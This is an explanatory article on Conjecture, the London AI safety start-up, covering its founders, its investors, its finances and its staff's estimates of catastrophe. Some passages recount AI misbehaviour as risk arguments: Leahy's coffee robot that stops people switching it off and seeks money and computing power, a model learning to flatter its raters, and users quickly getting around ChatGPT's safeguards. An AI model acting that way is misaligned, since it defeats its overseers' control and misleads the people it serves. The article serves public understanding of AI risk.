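# Conjecture: how an AI safety company whose founders expected catastrophe was funded by technology investors

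## What was Conjecture, and how does a start-up differ from a grant-funded research group?

Conjecture was a London company that tried to make advanced artificial intelligence safe and to earn money doing it. Connor Leahy, its chief executive, founded it with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. They thought AI might well end in catastrophe, and they funded their work mostly with money from technology investors, at a time when foundations and private donors funded much of the research on AI safety. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending.

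People who warn that AI may kill everyone are not obvious candidates for investment in AI. One reading of Conjecture's history is that investors reward public statements that AI is likely to cause catastrophe. Testing that reading requires knowing who the founders were and what investors get in return for their money.

### The company and its founders

Accounts differ on when Conjecture began. The company's *Our Story* gives March 2022, and *Conjecture* (2022), an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, also gives 2022. Other accounts give late 2021, probably because a team of four was already at work then. In *Conjecture*, an essay for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) recalled a group of seven in a cramped coworking space in central London, which would put them there in early 2022. The public heard of the company on 8 April 2022, and the next day Leahy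 told readers that it had been "in the making" for close to a year and that he had never kept it secret.

Leahy, a German-American, was studying at the Technical University of Munich in 2019 when OpenAI released GPT-2, a program that writes text by predicting the next word, according to TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. OpenAI at first withheld the full version, and Leahy began training a similar model in his dormitory room. He had about two years of professional machine-learning experience by the time he was running Conjecture. Black was an engineer who led the technical side of an effort to build large language models in the open. Alfour had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm with more than 30 staff that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. ControlAI, a campaign group, now lists Leahy as its US executive director in *Connor Leahy*.

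The open effort was EleutherAI, and most of Conjecture's early staff came from it too. In July 2020 a handful of enthusiasts opened a server on Discord, a chat service, hoping to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI kept on its own computers. Most of them were software engineers and hobbyists without academic posts, and they worked unpaid. For computing power, Leahy had free access to Google's AI chips, and in January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave pledged more hardware on condition that the group publish the finished model for anyone to use. According to EleutherAI's history of that first year, neither side paid the other. On New Year's Day 2021 the volunteers released the Pile, a huge collection of text for training language models. They then released a series of increasingly large models, starting with GPT-Neo in March and GPT-J in June.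 GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022, and its 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) made it the largest open model of its kind. The group gave safety as a primary motive, arguing that outsiders cannot study the dangers of models that companies keep private, although critics later accused it of speeding up AI development.

### What "scaling alignment research" meant

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It arises because developers adjust a language model's billions of parameters until its output scores well on some measure, instead of writing its behavior line by line. A good score doesn't always mean the model behaves as they wanted. For instance, a model that learns from people's ratings of its answers may learn to flatter the raters. That is a nuisance in a chatbot, but Conjecture's founders were thinking of superintelligence,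 AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, where a similar gap between score and intention could be fatal.

When Conjecture launched in 2022, its stated subject was alignment, which in Leahy's sense means building a system that wants what its users want. Leahy later separated out a smaller problem, which he called control. This means building systems whose limits people know and which do exactly what someone tells them, "nothing more, nothing less". In 2024 he wrote that nobody had a solution to alignment and that Conjecture was therefore working on control.

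The founders introduced the company in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (2022), a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety community debates its ideas. They wrote that they aimed "to scale alignment research", which partly meant making the effort larger. Leahy answered readers' questions over the following days in a thread by Adam Shimi, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022). He said that within five years he wanted to be able to take a billion dollars and turn it into many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing a separate research bet. He did not have that money, but he wanted an organization that could spend it well, and he expected a shortage of talented people to hold it back more than anything else. Shimi, a researcher who had joined the company, was to run an incubator for newcomers with unusual ideas.

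Conjecture (2022) set out its first research directions in the announcement on its website. One was interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a neural network, with methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. Another was to treat language models as simulators, which can imitate many characters and kinds of text without having goals of their own. Conjecture also planned to search the history of alignment research for ideas that people had dropped too early.

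The team planned to study large models by training its own, close to the best then available. It promised not to push the "capabilities frontier", meaning it would not build anything more powerful than what already existed. It also planned to keep its findings private by default, in case they helped someone else build dangerous AI. The plan was expensive because large models need a great deal of computing power. When asked about money, Leahy said the company would sell software built on top of its models. It had no product when the first investors bought part of the company. The founders wrote that they had not decided what the product would be, and that it might be a set of models for other firms to use, a tool for interpretability or something else.

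### How a grant works and how an investment works

A research group applies for a grant by sending a foundation a description of a project, a budget and a timeline. If the foundation agrees, the group spends the money on the project and doesn't have to repay it. The foundation owns no part of the results. When the grant runs out, the group has to apply again, and the funder influences it mainly through the power to refuse. In 2022 much of the grant money for AI safety came from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

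An investor buys shares. Like a grant, this money is not a loan, and if the company fails the investor usually gets nothing back. But if the company succeeds, the shares can be worth far more than the investor paid. Suppose an investor pays $2 million for 20% of a start-up, a price that values the whole company at $10 million. If a larger firm later buys the start-up for $200 million, the investor's 20% brings in $40 million. In practice it would be less, because a growing company keeps selling new shares, and each sale reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own. If new shares come to make up a fifth of the total, the original 20% falls to 16%, worth $32 million. Young companies rarely pay dividends, so the investor usually receives nothing until someone buys the company or the investor's shares in it.

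Venture capital is this kind of investment done in bulk, in the hope that a few large successes pay for many failures. Take a fund that puts $1 million into each of 20 companies. Fourteen fail, five return the original million, and one returns $40 million. The fund has turned $20 million into $45 million, but without the single success it would have had $5 million left. An investor who thinks this way can live with a company that will probably fail. A company that will certainly do modestly well is harder to love: a 5% chance of a fortyfold return is worth, on average, twice the stake, which beats a guaranteed return of one and a half times. (The figures are invented, though the lopsided pattern is the one venture investors plan around.)

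A venture capital firm mostly manages other people's money and has to return it with a profit, while an angel investor puts in personal money and can back a company out of curiosity or conviction. Conjecture described its money as venture capital, but every backer its founders named in April 2022 was an individual, so the label alone doesn't show how much profit those backers expected.

Start-ups usually raise money by selling new shares in rounds. The early rounds are called seed, Series A and Series B. Before each round, the founders have to persuade investors that the company is worth the price, which is ideally higher than in the previous round. Shares also tend to carry votes, which can give investors a say in what the company does, though Conjecture's founders kept voting control.

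### What each kind of money asks for

A grant-funded group has to show that it did what it said it would do and that the work helped. Arkose, for example, was a small organization that tried to draw professionals into AI safety. Its closing notice, *Arkose is closing*, reports that the team held one-on-one calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, and that 78% of them credited the first call with accelerating their involvement. That figure is evidence that the work served the grants' purpose, though it relies on participants' own assessments. Arkose still shut down for lack of money, after applying to all the major funders in its area and several minor ones and receiving little or no feedback.

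A start-up can also close because it can't find its next funder, but it lacks different evidence from a grant-funded group. Willison (2025) quotes Paul Biggar, founder of the software company Dark, on why Biggar, the investors and the board decided to close it. The product was eight years old and had "no traction", meaning too few people used it, and no new investor was going to fund it. A survey of grateful users would have done little to help, because investors want to see growth or a believable story about future growth.

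Investors in a company as young as Conjecture have to rely mostly on its story about the future. When a reader asked how long the investors would wait for a profit, Leahy replied that they were looking for progress more than profitability. The company would spend its first few months on models and infrastructure, then try out several subscription products and develop whichever proved popular. He argued that AI was moving so fast that choosing a main product immediately would make no sense even for the investors. This is Leahy's account of what his investors wanted, given in launch week to readers worried about commercial pressure. Still, it fits how venture capital works, since early profits matter much less to such investors than the size of the possible success.

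By early 2023, EleutherAI's members had concluded that they could not keep doing serious research on top of a forty-hour job. Leahy and Black stepped down from running it to concentrate on Conjecture, while the volunteers who stayed set up a non-profit institute to be funded by donations and grants. In its announcement, EleutherAI listed 28 papers, dozens of trained models and 10 released codebases from the previous 18 months, and invited readers to donate.

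In a post marking Conjecture's second anniversary a year later, Leahy listed different kinds of progress, although the two organizations had grown out of the same chat server. The staff had increased from 7 to 20, and the company had its first enterprise customers. It had also committed to cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI from bounded parts that reason in ways people can follow. Leahy presented this both as a safety method and as "the AI businesses actually want to buy". He admitted that most of what Conjecture had tried had not worked, which is less damaging with investors who expect most bets to fail. Neither post was a formal report to funders, and Leahy may have told his investors something different in private.

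### Timeline

Several of the dates below come from the EA Forum's list of posts about the company and from a copy of Conjecture's research page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | A first team of four starts work. |
| March 2022 | Conjecture's own date for its founding. |
| 8 April 2022 | The founders announce the company and name some of its investors. |
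| 23 September 2022 | Black posts interpretability research, on the "polytope lens". |
| 25 February 2023 | Conjecture publishes its cognitive emulation proposal. |
| 12 June 2023 | Anonymous critics post a long critique of the company. |
| November 2023 | Leahy takes part in the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. |
| 15 February 2024 | Leahy reports a staff of 20 and the first enterprise customers. |
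| 2 December 2024 | Conjecture publishes a roadmap for "cognitive software". |
| March 2026 | Leahy announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close. |

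## How likely did Conjecture's founders think catastrophe was?

Leahy talked as though he expected catastrophe, but the numbers he gave in public were mostly about when powerful AI would arrive. A date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) is not an estimate of catastrophe, since someone can expect AGI next year and think it will go well. People who give catastrophe estimates, or "p(doom)", don't always say whether they mean that everyone dies or that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. By September 2026 these estimates had reached the general public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

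### What Leahy said, and when

Leahy discussed the subject in public well before Conjecture existed. Thompson's (2023) archive page, *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts*, lists a November 2020 panel on alignment and a January 2021 interview, more than three hours long, that covers how an AI might manipulate people. Later in 2021, Leahy told the podcast host Jim Rutt that large language models might bring very severe risks in the very near term (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 033*).

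Leahy spoke with Rutt again on 16 July, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038* (2021). He estimated that AGI was five to 15 years away, and said people were in very deep trouble if it came soon and nobody had learned how to align it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, Rutt also recalls a private talk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Rutt said Yudkowsky had admitted to thinking humanity was probably doomed, but believed that even a 1% chance of escape made the work worthwhile. Leahy agreed, though it is hard to tell whether he agreed that humanity was probably doomed or only that the work was worthwhile.

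Conjecture had its first investors by the week it launched, in April 2022. A reader of adamShimi's question thread asked what would keep the company honest if it were the first to build an aligned, interpretable AGI. Leahy replied that anyone having such a system would be "a top .1% scenario". A future outside the best 0.1% could still be good, so his answer doesn't imply a 99.9% chance of doom. He was blunter with an interviewer in 2022, saying that he expected to die and expected the effort to fail, but would give it a good try anyway.

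In January 2023 Leahy gave what he called his "joke timeline" for AGI on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He put the chance of AGI at 30% within four or five years, 50% by 2030 or 2035, and 99% by 2100. The host asked whether AI companies should be worth more if he was right. Leahy said this wasn't obvious, because a market that shared his opinions might bet against the companies on the grounds that "they're going to kill everybody".

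In 2023, a LessWrong commenter wrote from memory that Leahy put the chance of "doom" at something like 90%. The commenter did not say whether "doom" meant extinction or something short of it.

Later interviews included estimates of how much time was left. The description of Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025), a German interview that one listing dates to October 2025, gives perhaps 18 months until a "point of no return". In August 2026, in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, the host Ashby (2026) summarized Leahy as saying that two to three years remained before the situation became catastrophic, and that he was unsure whether the point of no return had already passed. The two estimates may be compatible, because a point of no return can come well before the harm. Both are hosts' paraphrases, however, and hosts have some reason to lead with the most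 frightening version.

The April 2022 launch post lists Black and Alfour as Leahy's co-founders. According to the post, the company assumed that AGI would come soon and would probably be based on existing machine-learning methods. The company did not give a probability of catastrophe alongside this assumption.

### Why they expected it to go badly

Leahy explained his reasons at length in June 2023 to Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He began by saying that nobody writes a neural network's behavior the way programmers write ordinary software, and that these systems are "more like they're grown". He made the same point again in November 2024 in Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), an episode about The Compendium, a long document on the dangers of AGI.

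Nobody can examine the numbers that training produces and work out what the system will try to do. Leahy told Greenberg that researchers had "no idea" how the systems worked. Greenberg thought this was an exaggeration, and Leahy revised it to "basically no idea". As evidence, he said that OpenAI's engineers had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, but Twitter users had got around their efforts in two hours. ChatGPT could explain quite well what its makers wanted, but a cleverly worded prompt could still get it to do something else. Leahy still thought the problem was solvable, and guessed that the best physicists might solve it in ten years if they dropped string theory and studied neural networks.

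Leahy used a thought experiment to explain why most goals could make a machine dangerous, and so why not knowing its goals is alarming. A robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible may smash through a wall on the way to the coffee machine. Even without a will to live, it will stop anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, as do money and computing power, so a capable system has reason to seek all three. When Rutt suggested a built-in rule against harming humans, Leahy replied that nobody knew how to turn that into code. Almost any action might lead to someone's harm, so a robot that took the rule literally would shut itself down.

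Leahy also thought that people's ability to control AI was falling behind its capabilities. In 2021 he gave the example of a change to Google Maps that, by his account, unintentionally sent heavy traffic through a quiet Los Angeles neighborhood. He thought it arrogant to expect to control systems smarter than people if companies could not predict what simple algorithms would do. Two years later he predicted that each two-year period would bring at least as much progress as the one before. People usually learn to manage a technology by fixing what went wrong after accidents, but Leahy feared that the first serious accident with a superintelligence would leave nobody able to fix anything.

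Stopping is the obvious remedy, but competition makes it difficult. By 2023 Leahy considered the coffee robot the old-fashioned answer to people who said they would simply turn a dangerous AI off. The newer answer was that they wouldn't, because companies whose share prices depended on AI were connecting it to everything they could. He had been trying AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model set its own sub-goals and carry them out, and found that the example goal it came with was to make as much money as possible. Inverted Passion's *Artificial general intelligence is risky by default*, an interviewer's notes from Leahy's EleutherAI days, credits him with calling safety research "philosophy on a deadline" and describes thousands of companies hurrying to improve their systems.

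People can accept every step of these arguments and still estimate different probabilities of catastrophe. They may think that researchers will probably solve the problem in time, or that governments will step in after some smaller disaster. Greenberg raised the second possibility. Leahy answered that experts had warned of a pandemic for 20 years and governments still reacted to COVID far too late. Disagreements like this one, which are as much about institutions as about AI, account for a good part of the difference between a 10% estimate and a 90% one.

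### What the staff thought

In May 2023, Conjecture published a survey of 23 of its staff, which Maris Sala had carried out in April (Conjecture, 2023). Sala asked them how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Sala also asked how likely AI was to cause the same outcome for any reason, including people using it to do harm.

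The median answers were 70% and 80%. The averages were lower, at 59% and 71%, because a minority gave much smaller figures, although nobody went below 10%. Three people put the broader risk above 90%. Sala set no time limit and suspected that most respondents had this century in mind. The answers also allowed for whatever good Conjecture's work and other people's safety research might do, so the staff were forecasting these odds with themselves already on the case. (The write-up has one slip. It treats an employee who gave the broader question the higher figure as having probably misread it, when a higher figure there is perfectly consistent, since the broader question includes the narrower one. Sala presumably meant the reverse.)

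Eighteen people also estimated when AGI would arrive, and most said 2030 or 2035. Sala had borrowed the definition of AGI from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Its forecast at the time was 2031, and Sala thought the staff had probably anchored on that date.

A survey like this is decent evidence of what people at Conjecture believed but poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. People who think AI is harmless rarely join an alignment start-up, and those who join then work with worried colleagues. The LessWrong commenter who remembered the 90% figure argued that the results would be much the same whatever the real danger, and that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be far stronger evidence. Conjecture did not say how many employees had declined to answer or whether the founders were among the 23. The survey also cannot show whether anyone's opinion had changed, because it was a single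 survey taken a year after the company announced its investors.

### How the estimates compare with other people's

Two other groups have answered similar questions. The first was 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* brought their answers to a wide audience. The second was 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields.

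| Who answered | When | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture staff | April 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment because people cannot control AI | Median 70% |
| Conjecture staff | April 2023 | The same, from AI for any reason | Median 80% |
| AI researchers | Fall 2023 | AI causing human extinction or something as bad | 5% in the headline result; 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the wording |
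| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, so Conjecture's staff were far from the mainstream of the field. The summit attendees are a closer comparison because they too had chosen to work on threats to humanity's survival, yet their median was still about a third of Conjecture's. The question as reported also wasn't limited to AI, so their figure for AI alone could only be the same or lower. The 2100 cutoff may explain a little of the difference. But working on such threats doesn't by itself explain Conjecture's numbers, and the company seems to have gathered people from the more pessimistic end of that field.

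The field has, by contrast, moved closer to Leahy's view on timing. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The summit attendees' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, between the two dates Leahy had given three years earlier.

Some respected researchers outside the company now speak with similar urgency. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation, lectured in Toronto in November 2026. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he saw a reasonable chance that within a year or two AI progress would look risky enough for developers to want to slow it down. A forecast of how risky progress will look is different from a probability of catastrophe. Christiano himself thought developers should probably slow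 down immediately. In December 2022, he had debated alignment with Alfour in a written exchange that Conjecture later published.

### Which came first, the belief or the money?

Leahy says that Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub, contacted EleutherAI around September or October 2021 and soon asked him whether he had thought of starting a company. Friedman later invested in Conjecture. Leahy had already been warning publicly about advanced AI for most of a year by then, so his concern did not come from Conjecture's investors.

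His argument changed little afterward. He told the coffee-robot story to Rutt in July 2021 and again, almost unaltered, to Greenberg in June 2023. In July 2021 he gave a range of five to 15 years, or 2026 to 2036, and both of the dates he gave in January 2023 for a 50% chance of AGI fall within it. If investment had rewarded him for more frightening forecasts, his dates would probably have moved earlier.

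Leahy had a commercial interest in AI before Conjecture. In 2021 he worked for Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that planned to sell the use of large models, and he told Rutt that the company thought the technology was about to become extremely important to the economy. His job gave him an incentive to say that AI would soon be powerful, but little incentive to warn that it might kill everyone.

It is less clear whether Leahy's estimate of the odds of catastrophe rose. The staff medians, the remembered 90% and the remark about expecting to die all date from after the investment, and his warnings to Rutt in 2021 included no percentages. He may well have grown more pessimistic, but money is not the only possible cause. He made the remark about dying while discussing an essay Yudkowsky had published in April 2022, which argued that humanity should aim to die with dignity. In March 2023, a month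 before Sala surveyed the staff, OpenAI released GPT-4, which Leahy cited to Greenberg as a reason for urgency.

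## Who invested in Conjecture, how much, and on what terms?

Friedman was one of seven investors Conjecture's founders named when they announced the company in April 2022. All seven had made their careers in technology or cryptocurrency. The founders said there were others, and a venture capital firm later listed Conjecture among its investments. Neither the company nor its investors have published a full list of shareholders or what each paid, so any estimate of the total must rely on the company's accounts and its critics.

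### The named investors

| Investor | Who they were in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nat Friedman | Technology investor who had recently stepped down as chief executive of GitHub |
| Daniel Gross | Investor and co-founder of a start-up accelerator, a program that funds and coaches new companies |
| Patrick and John Collison | Brothers who founded Stripe, an online payments company |
| Arthur Breitman | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos |
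| Andrej Karpathy | Founding member of OpenAI, and head of AI at Tesla until July |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Chief executive of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and a large donor to effective altruist causes |
| Plural, through Ian Hogarth | Venture capital firm that Hogarth had helped to found |

Everyone on the list except Plural looks like an angel investor. This is a little uncertain, because the founders' announcement gave only names and rich people often invest through a company or a fund. Plural's web page about Conjecture lists Hogarth as the investor but gives no sum, date or percentage. Hogarth also owned Conjecture shares personally. He had founded Songkick, a concert-listings start-up, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018.

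At least two investors had some connection with the founders' earlier work. Friedman had approached EleutherAI in 2021, and Breitman's Tezos relied on software from Alfour's previous firm. Both had reasons to think the founders were capable engineers, whatever they thought of the founders' views on catastrophe.

### How much Conjecture raised

Anonymous critics wrote in a June 2023 post that Conjecture had received roughly $10 million in funding in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Elsewhere in the post, they wrote that it had raised "at least" that much in its last round. Conjecture's leaders saw a draft and called it a "hit piece", but did not dispute the $10 million. This is only weak support for the figure, since they had refused to answer the post line by line.

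Other websites give higher totals on thin evidence. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, lists two seed rounds of $10 million each, in February and October 2022, which would total $20 million for the year if both are real. But it gives no source and may have recorded one round twice, and its first date is before Conjecture was legally formed on 9 March 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Total Funding Raised* (2026) gives $25 million, which the wiki's own automated check rates "unverifiable". The check loaded a browser-verification message instead of a TechCrunch article, and then a marketing page on Conjecture's website with no financial information.

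The accounts that Conjecture must file with Companies House, the British company register, are more useful. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a page on a business-data site, summarizes them. It gives the figures for the end of 2024 and the change over the year, so the figures for the end of 2023 can be calculated.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in the bank | £7.66 million | £2.86 million |
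| Total assets | £8.94 million | £4.34 million |
| Total liabilities (what the company owed) | £21.14 million | £0.38 million |
| Net assets (assets minus liabilities) | −£12.20 million | £3.96 million |

Conjecture's cash at the end of 2023 suggests that $10 million is too low a figure for its total funding. It had £7.66 million in the bank, or nearly $10 million at the exchange rate of the time, after more than a year of paying about 20 people and for computing. A company that raised $10 million in 2022 and spent steadily for nearly two years would not still have almost all of it. Some of the extra money could have come from customers or grants, but Leahy reported the first enterprise customers only in February 2024, so investors or lenders probably supplied most of it.

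Conjecture owed about £21 million (roughly $27 million) at the end of 2023 and almost nothing a year later. Its bank balance fell by only £4.8 million over that year, too little to have repaid the debt. Unless new money came in to repay it, Conjecture's creditors must have written off the debt or exchanged it for shares.

An exchange for shares would be ordinary, because investors in young companies often provide money under an agreement that turns it into shares later, usually at the next funding round. This lets both sides put off agreeing on a share price. Until then, the company's accountants may record the money as a liability. If Conjecture's investors used agreements like this, they may have put in around £21 million by the end of 2023.

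Conjecture had at least eight backers, but Endole reports only one shareholder in Conjecture Ltd. The investors may instead have bought shares in a parent company, which lent their money to the London business and later canceled the loan. Or the creditor may have been someone else, since Endole doesn't identify it.

A total of $20 million to $30 million by the end of 2023 therefore looks more plausible than $10 million. The critics may still have been right about 2022 if more money arrived in 2023. A complete share register or a statement from the company would establish the total.

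Some charitable money also passed through Conjecture, but it was not invested in the company and doesn't count toward the investment total or the valuation. Open Philanthropy, then the largest effective altruism funder, recommended $223,569 for ARENA, a training program for engineers who want to work on alignment. It also made a grant toward a London extension of MATS, a research program that pairs newcomers with mentors. Conjecture was to provide office space and practical support for the extension. The critics described Conjecture as the fiscal sponsor of both programs, meaning that it received and managed money on their behalf.

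### Who controlled the company

During launch week, a reader asked the founders what they meant by having complete control of the company, and whether shareholders could sue if it acted against their financial interests. The founders replied that they had "a supermajority of voting shares and full board control" and hoped to keep both indefinitely. They had told investors that they never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public, which they did not plan to do.

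The board appoints the chief executive and approves large decisions, and shareholders can elect or remove its directors. In a British company, this normally takes a simple majority of shareholder votes, but changing the articles of association, the company's rulebook, takes 75%.

Critics said that venture capitalists owned around a third of Conjecture and that the founders held most of the votes, which fits what the founders said. If every share had one vote, the founders could choose the whole board, but the investors could block any change to the articles by voting together. The founders could have prevented such a block by selling the investors shares with fewer votes or none, as many technology companies do. Neither the founders nor the critics said whether the company had done so.

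The founders' control later passed largely to Leahy. Black resigned as a director on 20 December 2023, and the company filed new articles and shareholder resolutions the following month. By early 2026 Endole listed Leahy as the only director and the only "person with significant control", a legal category for anyone holding more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. Alfour may still have owned a smaller stake.

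Under this arrangement, investors who wanted faster growth could not outvote the founders to dismiss Leahy, sell the company to a larger AI developer or order the staff to publish research that the founders considered dangerous. This mattered more at Conjecture than at most start-ups, because the founders' promise not to build models more powerful than existing ones could have cost investors money.

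Voting control did not fully protect the founders from lawsuits. Directors of a British company have legal duties to the company, and a minority shareholder can go to court if the majority treats them unfairly. The founders' frankness probably helped them here, since an investor who bought shares after hearing that the founders would never give up control would have little basis for complaining that they kept it. Voting control also did not bind the founders themselves, who were free to drop their promise about powerful models.

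The main limit of voting control was that it could not provide more money. A start-up that spends more than it earns has to find new investors every year or two, and they can refuse, or ask for a board seat, a veto over important decisions or the right to be paid first if someone buys the company. Founders with all the votes can reject these demands, but then they have to find the money elsewhere. The critics expected this pressure to push Conjecture toward profitable products because, to their knowledge, many of its backers had little interest in alignment.

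Conjecture's accounts show that its bank balance fell by £4.8 million during 2024 to £2.86 million, enough for about seven more months at the same rate. Investors could have influenced a company in that position without a vote, by declining to invest again.

### What the company might have been worth

The critics' two figures, $10 million and a third of the company, allow a rough valuation, though it is only an illustration and not a record of what the investors agreed. If $10 million bought the whole third in one round, the company would have been worth $30 million after the investment, which investors call the post-money valuation. Subtracting the new cash gives a pre-money valuation of $20 million, which is what the investors would have thought the founders, their plans and their staff were worth.

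The implied valuation could be different if the investors bought their third in stages. For example, the earliest investors might have paid $3 million for 20% of the company, valuing it at $15 million. Later investors might then have paid $7 million for new shares that made up a sixth of the company after the sale, valuing it at $42 million. The new shares would dilute the first group's 20% to a sixth, so the two groups together would own a third and have paid $10 million. Those totals match the critics' figures, but the final valuation is 40% higher than if the investors had bought the third all at once.

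A larger total would imply a higher valuation, such as $75 million if investors paid $25 million for their third in a single round. The critics said only that most of the $10 million came from commercial investors, so some of it may not have bought shares, which would lower the valuation. Agreements that convert into shares later also make the valuation harder to calculate, because the investors' eventual percentage can depend on the price in a future round.

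The founders could not necessarily have sold the company for its valuation, even if that figure was accurate. Investors' shares often come with a right to be paid first in a sale, which can make them worth more than the founders' ordinary shares. In that case, multiplying the price of the investors' shares by the total number of shares overstates the company's value.

### What happened to Bankman-Fried's stake

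FTX collapsed in November 2022, seven months after the founders named Bankman-Fried as a backer. It is not publicly known what happened to his stake in Conjecture. It is also unclear whether he invested his own money or that of one of his companies.

In December the *Financial Times* published documents listing about 500 investments, worth more than $5.4 billion, by Alameda Research, the trading firm linked to FTX. *Inside Alameda's European startup portfolio* (O'Brien, 2023) covers the 16 European companies on the list, and Conjecture is not among them. A small investment would not necessarily have been left out, since the 16 include Aligned AI, another British alignment start-up, at $146,000. Conjecture is also not among the investments of more than $4 million anywhere on the list, which include almost $500 million in Anthropic.

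Bankman-Fried may have bought the shares personally, or they may be missing from the list. O'Brien warned that nobody could vouch that the list was complete, and found that it left out a $3 million investment in the Estonian firm 3Commas that appeared in another database. Many entries also have no country, so a search for European companies could miss one.

If an FTX company did own the stake, it passed to the managers winding up the business. Fortune's *FTX's venture investments in limbo with SBF in custody* (2022) reported that they planned to sell such holdings and return the money to customers. In February 2023 a court allowed them to sell some of the smaller ones, according to The Block's *Court approves sale of certain FTX investments, tokens and equity shares* (2023). FTX had made around 185 investments of $1 million or less, and the order covered both shares and promises of future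 shares. Conjecture could have been one of these investments, but neither article mentions it.

When an investor's shares are sold, the company that issued them doesn't usually lose money. After FTX collapsed, for example, 3Commas told its customers that Alameda had paid cash for its shares in the company and could not withdraw the money. Conjecture was probably in a similar position if Bankman-Fried had paid in full before November 2022, although Fortune reported that lawyers might still try to recover investments made with FTX customers' money. It was more certain that Conjecture would get no more money from him. FTX's failure also removed a large source of charitable funding for AI safety.

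### How Hogarth gave up his shares

Hogarth's stake became a public matter in June 2023, when the British government chose him to lead its new Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce had an initial £100 million and was to carry out AI safety research and advise on international standards. Its decisions could affect the value of companies Hogarth partly owned, including Conjecture. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a government press release of 18 June, said he had agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

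A later UK government register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four of his investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Stability AI and Lakera. Hogarth disposed of his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also agreed to take no part in decisions to buy from companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned in government with his business contacts.

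The sale price was fixed at the shares' value in June 2023, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job. Conjecture's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so someone must have estimated that value. The register gives neither the price nor the buyer.

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, which also had a stake in Conjecture, while he chaired the taskforce and its successor, the AI Safety Institute. The UK government had him agree to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell companies within the institute's scope. He also agreed to give up any direct financial interest in those companies, except where he was only a minor, passive investor in a shared fund. The government did not require Plural to sell, so the firm could have kept its stake in Conjecture after Hogarth sold his own.

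## Why did Conjecture seek investors, and what happened when it asked philanthropists?

The founders went to investors because they thought no charitable funder would give an unproven team as much money as they wanted, as soon as they wanted it. Within months they were also asking charitable funders for money. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, paid for training programs that Conjecture hosted, but its listed grants did not pay for the company's own research.

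### The case for a company

In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the founders wrote that a for-profit company with products would let them raise investment quickly "while maintaining as much freedom as possible to expand alignment research". They argued that appealing to more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported the mission, and that they could then offer researchers years of security to develop their ideas.

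A reader challenged this in the question-and-answer thread that Conjecture held during launch week. The reader said that funders linked to effective altruism (EA) seemed to have plenty of money, while products cost a lot to build and profitable ones tend to speed up the race between AI developers. Leahy replied that he had wanted an investment of roughly $10 million or more as soon as possible. He said EA funders were good at small and medium grants but were generally not interested in giving that much to a new team with slightly unusual ideas. He also said that Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA grantmaker, attached far more conditions than the "laissez-faire" investors he had met.

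He was less worried about products. A largely separate team would build them, so the work would take little time away from alignment. He thought existing AI was already capable enough for Conjecture to make a large profit without building anything more powerful.

Leahy was open to charitable money in principle. He wrote that Conjecture would change its strategy if Open Philanthropy and FTX offered $200 million a year for alignment work. When another reader mentioned having $100,000 to $1 million to donate to AI safety, he suggested they talk privately.

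The FTX Future Fund's figures support his point about size. The fund, the most free-spending of the new EA funders, opened in late February 2022. FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June it had made 76 grants and investments in AI worth about $20 million, averaging roughly $263,000. A $10 million award to Conjecture would have equaled half of that total.

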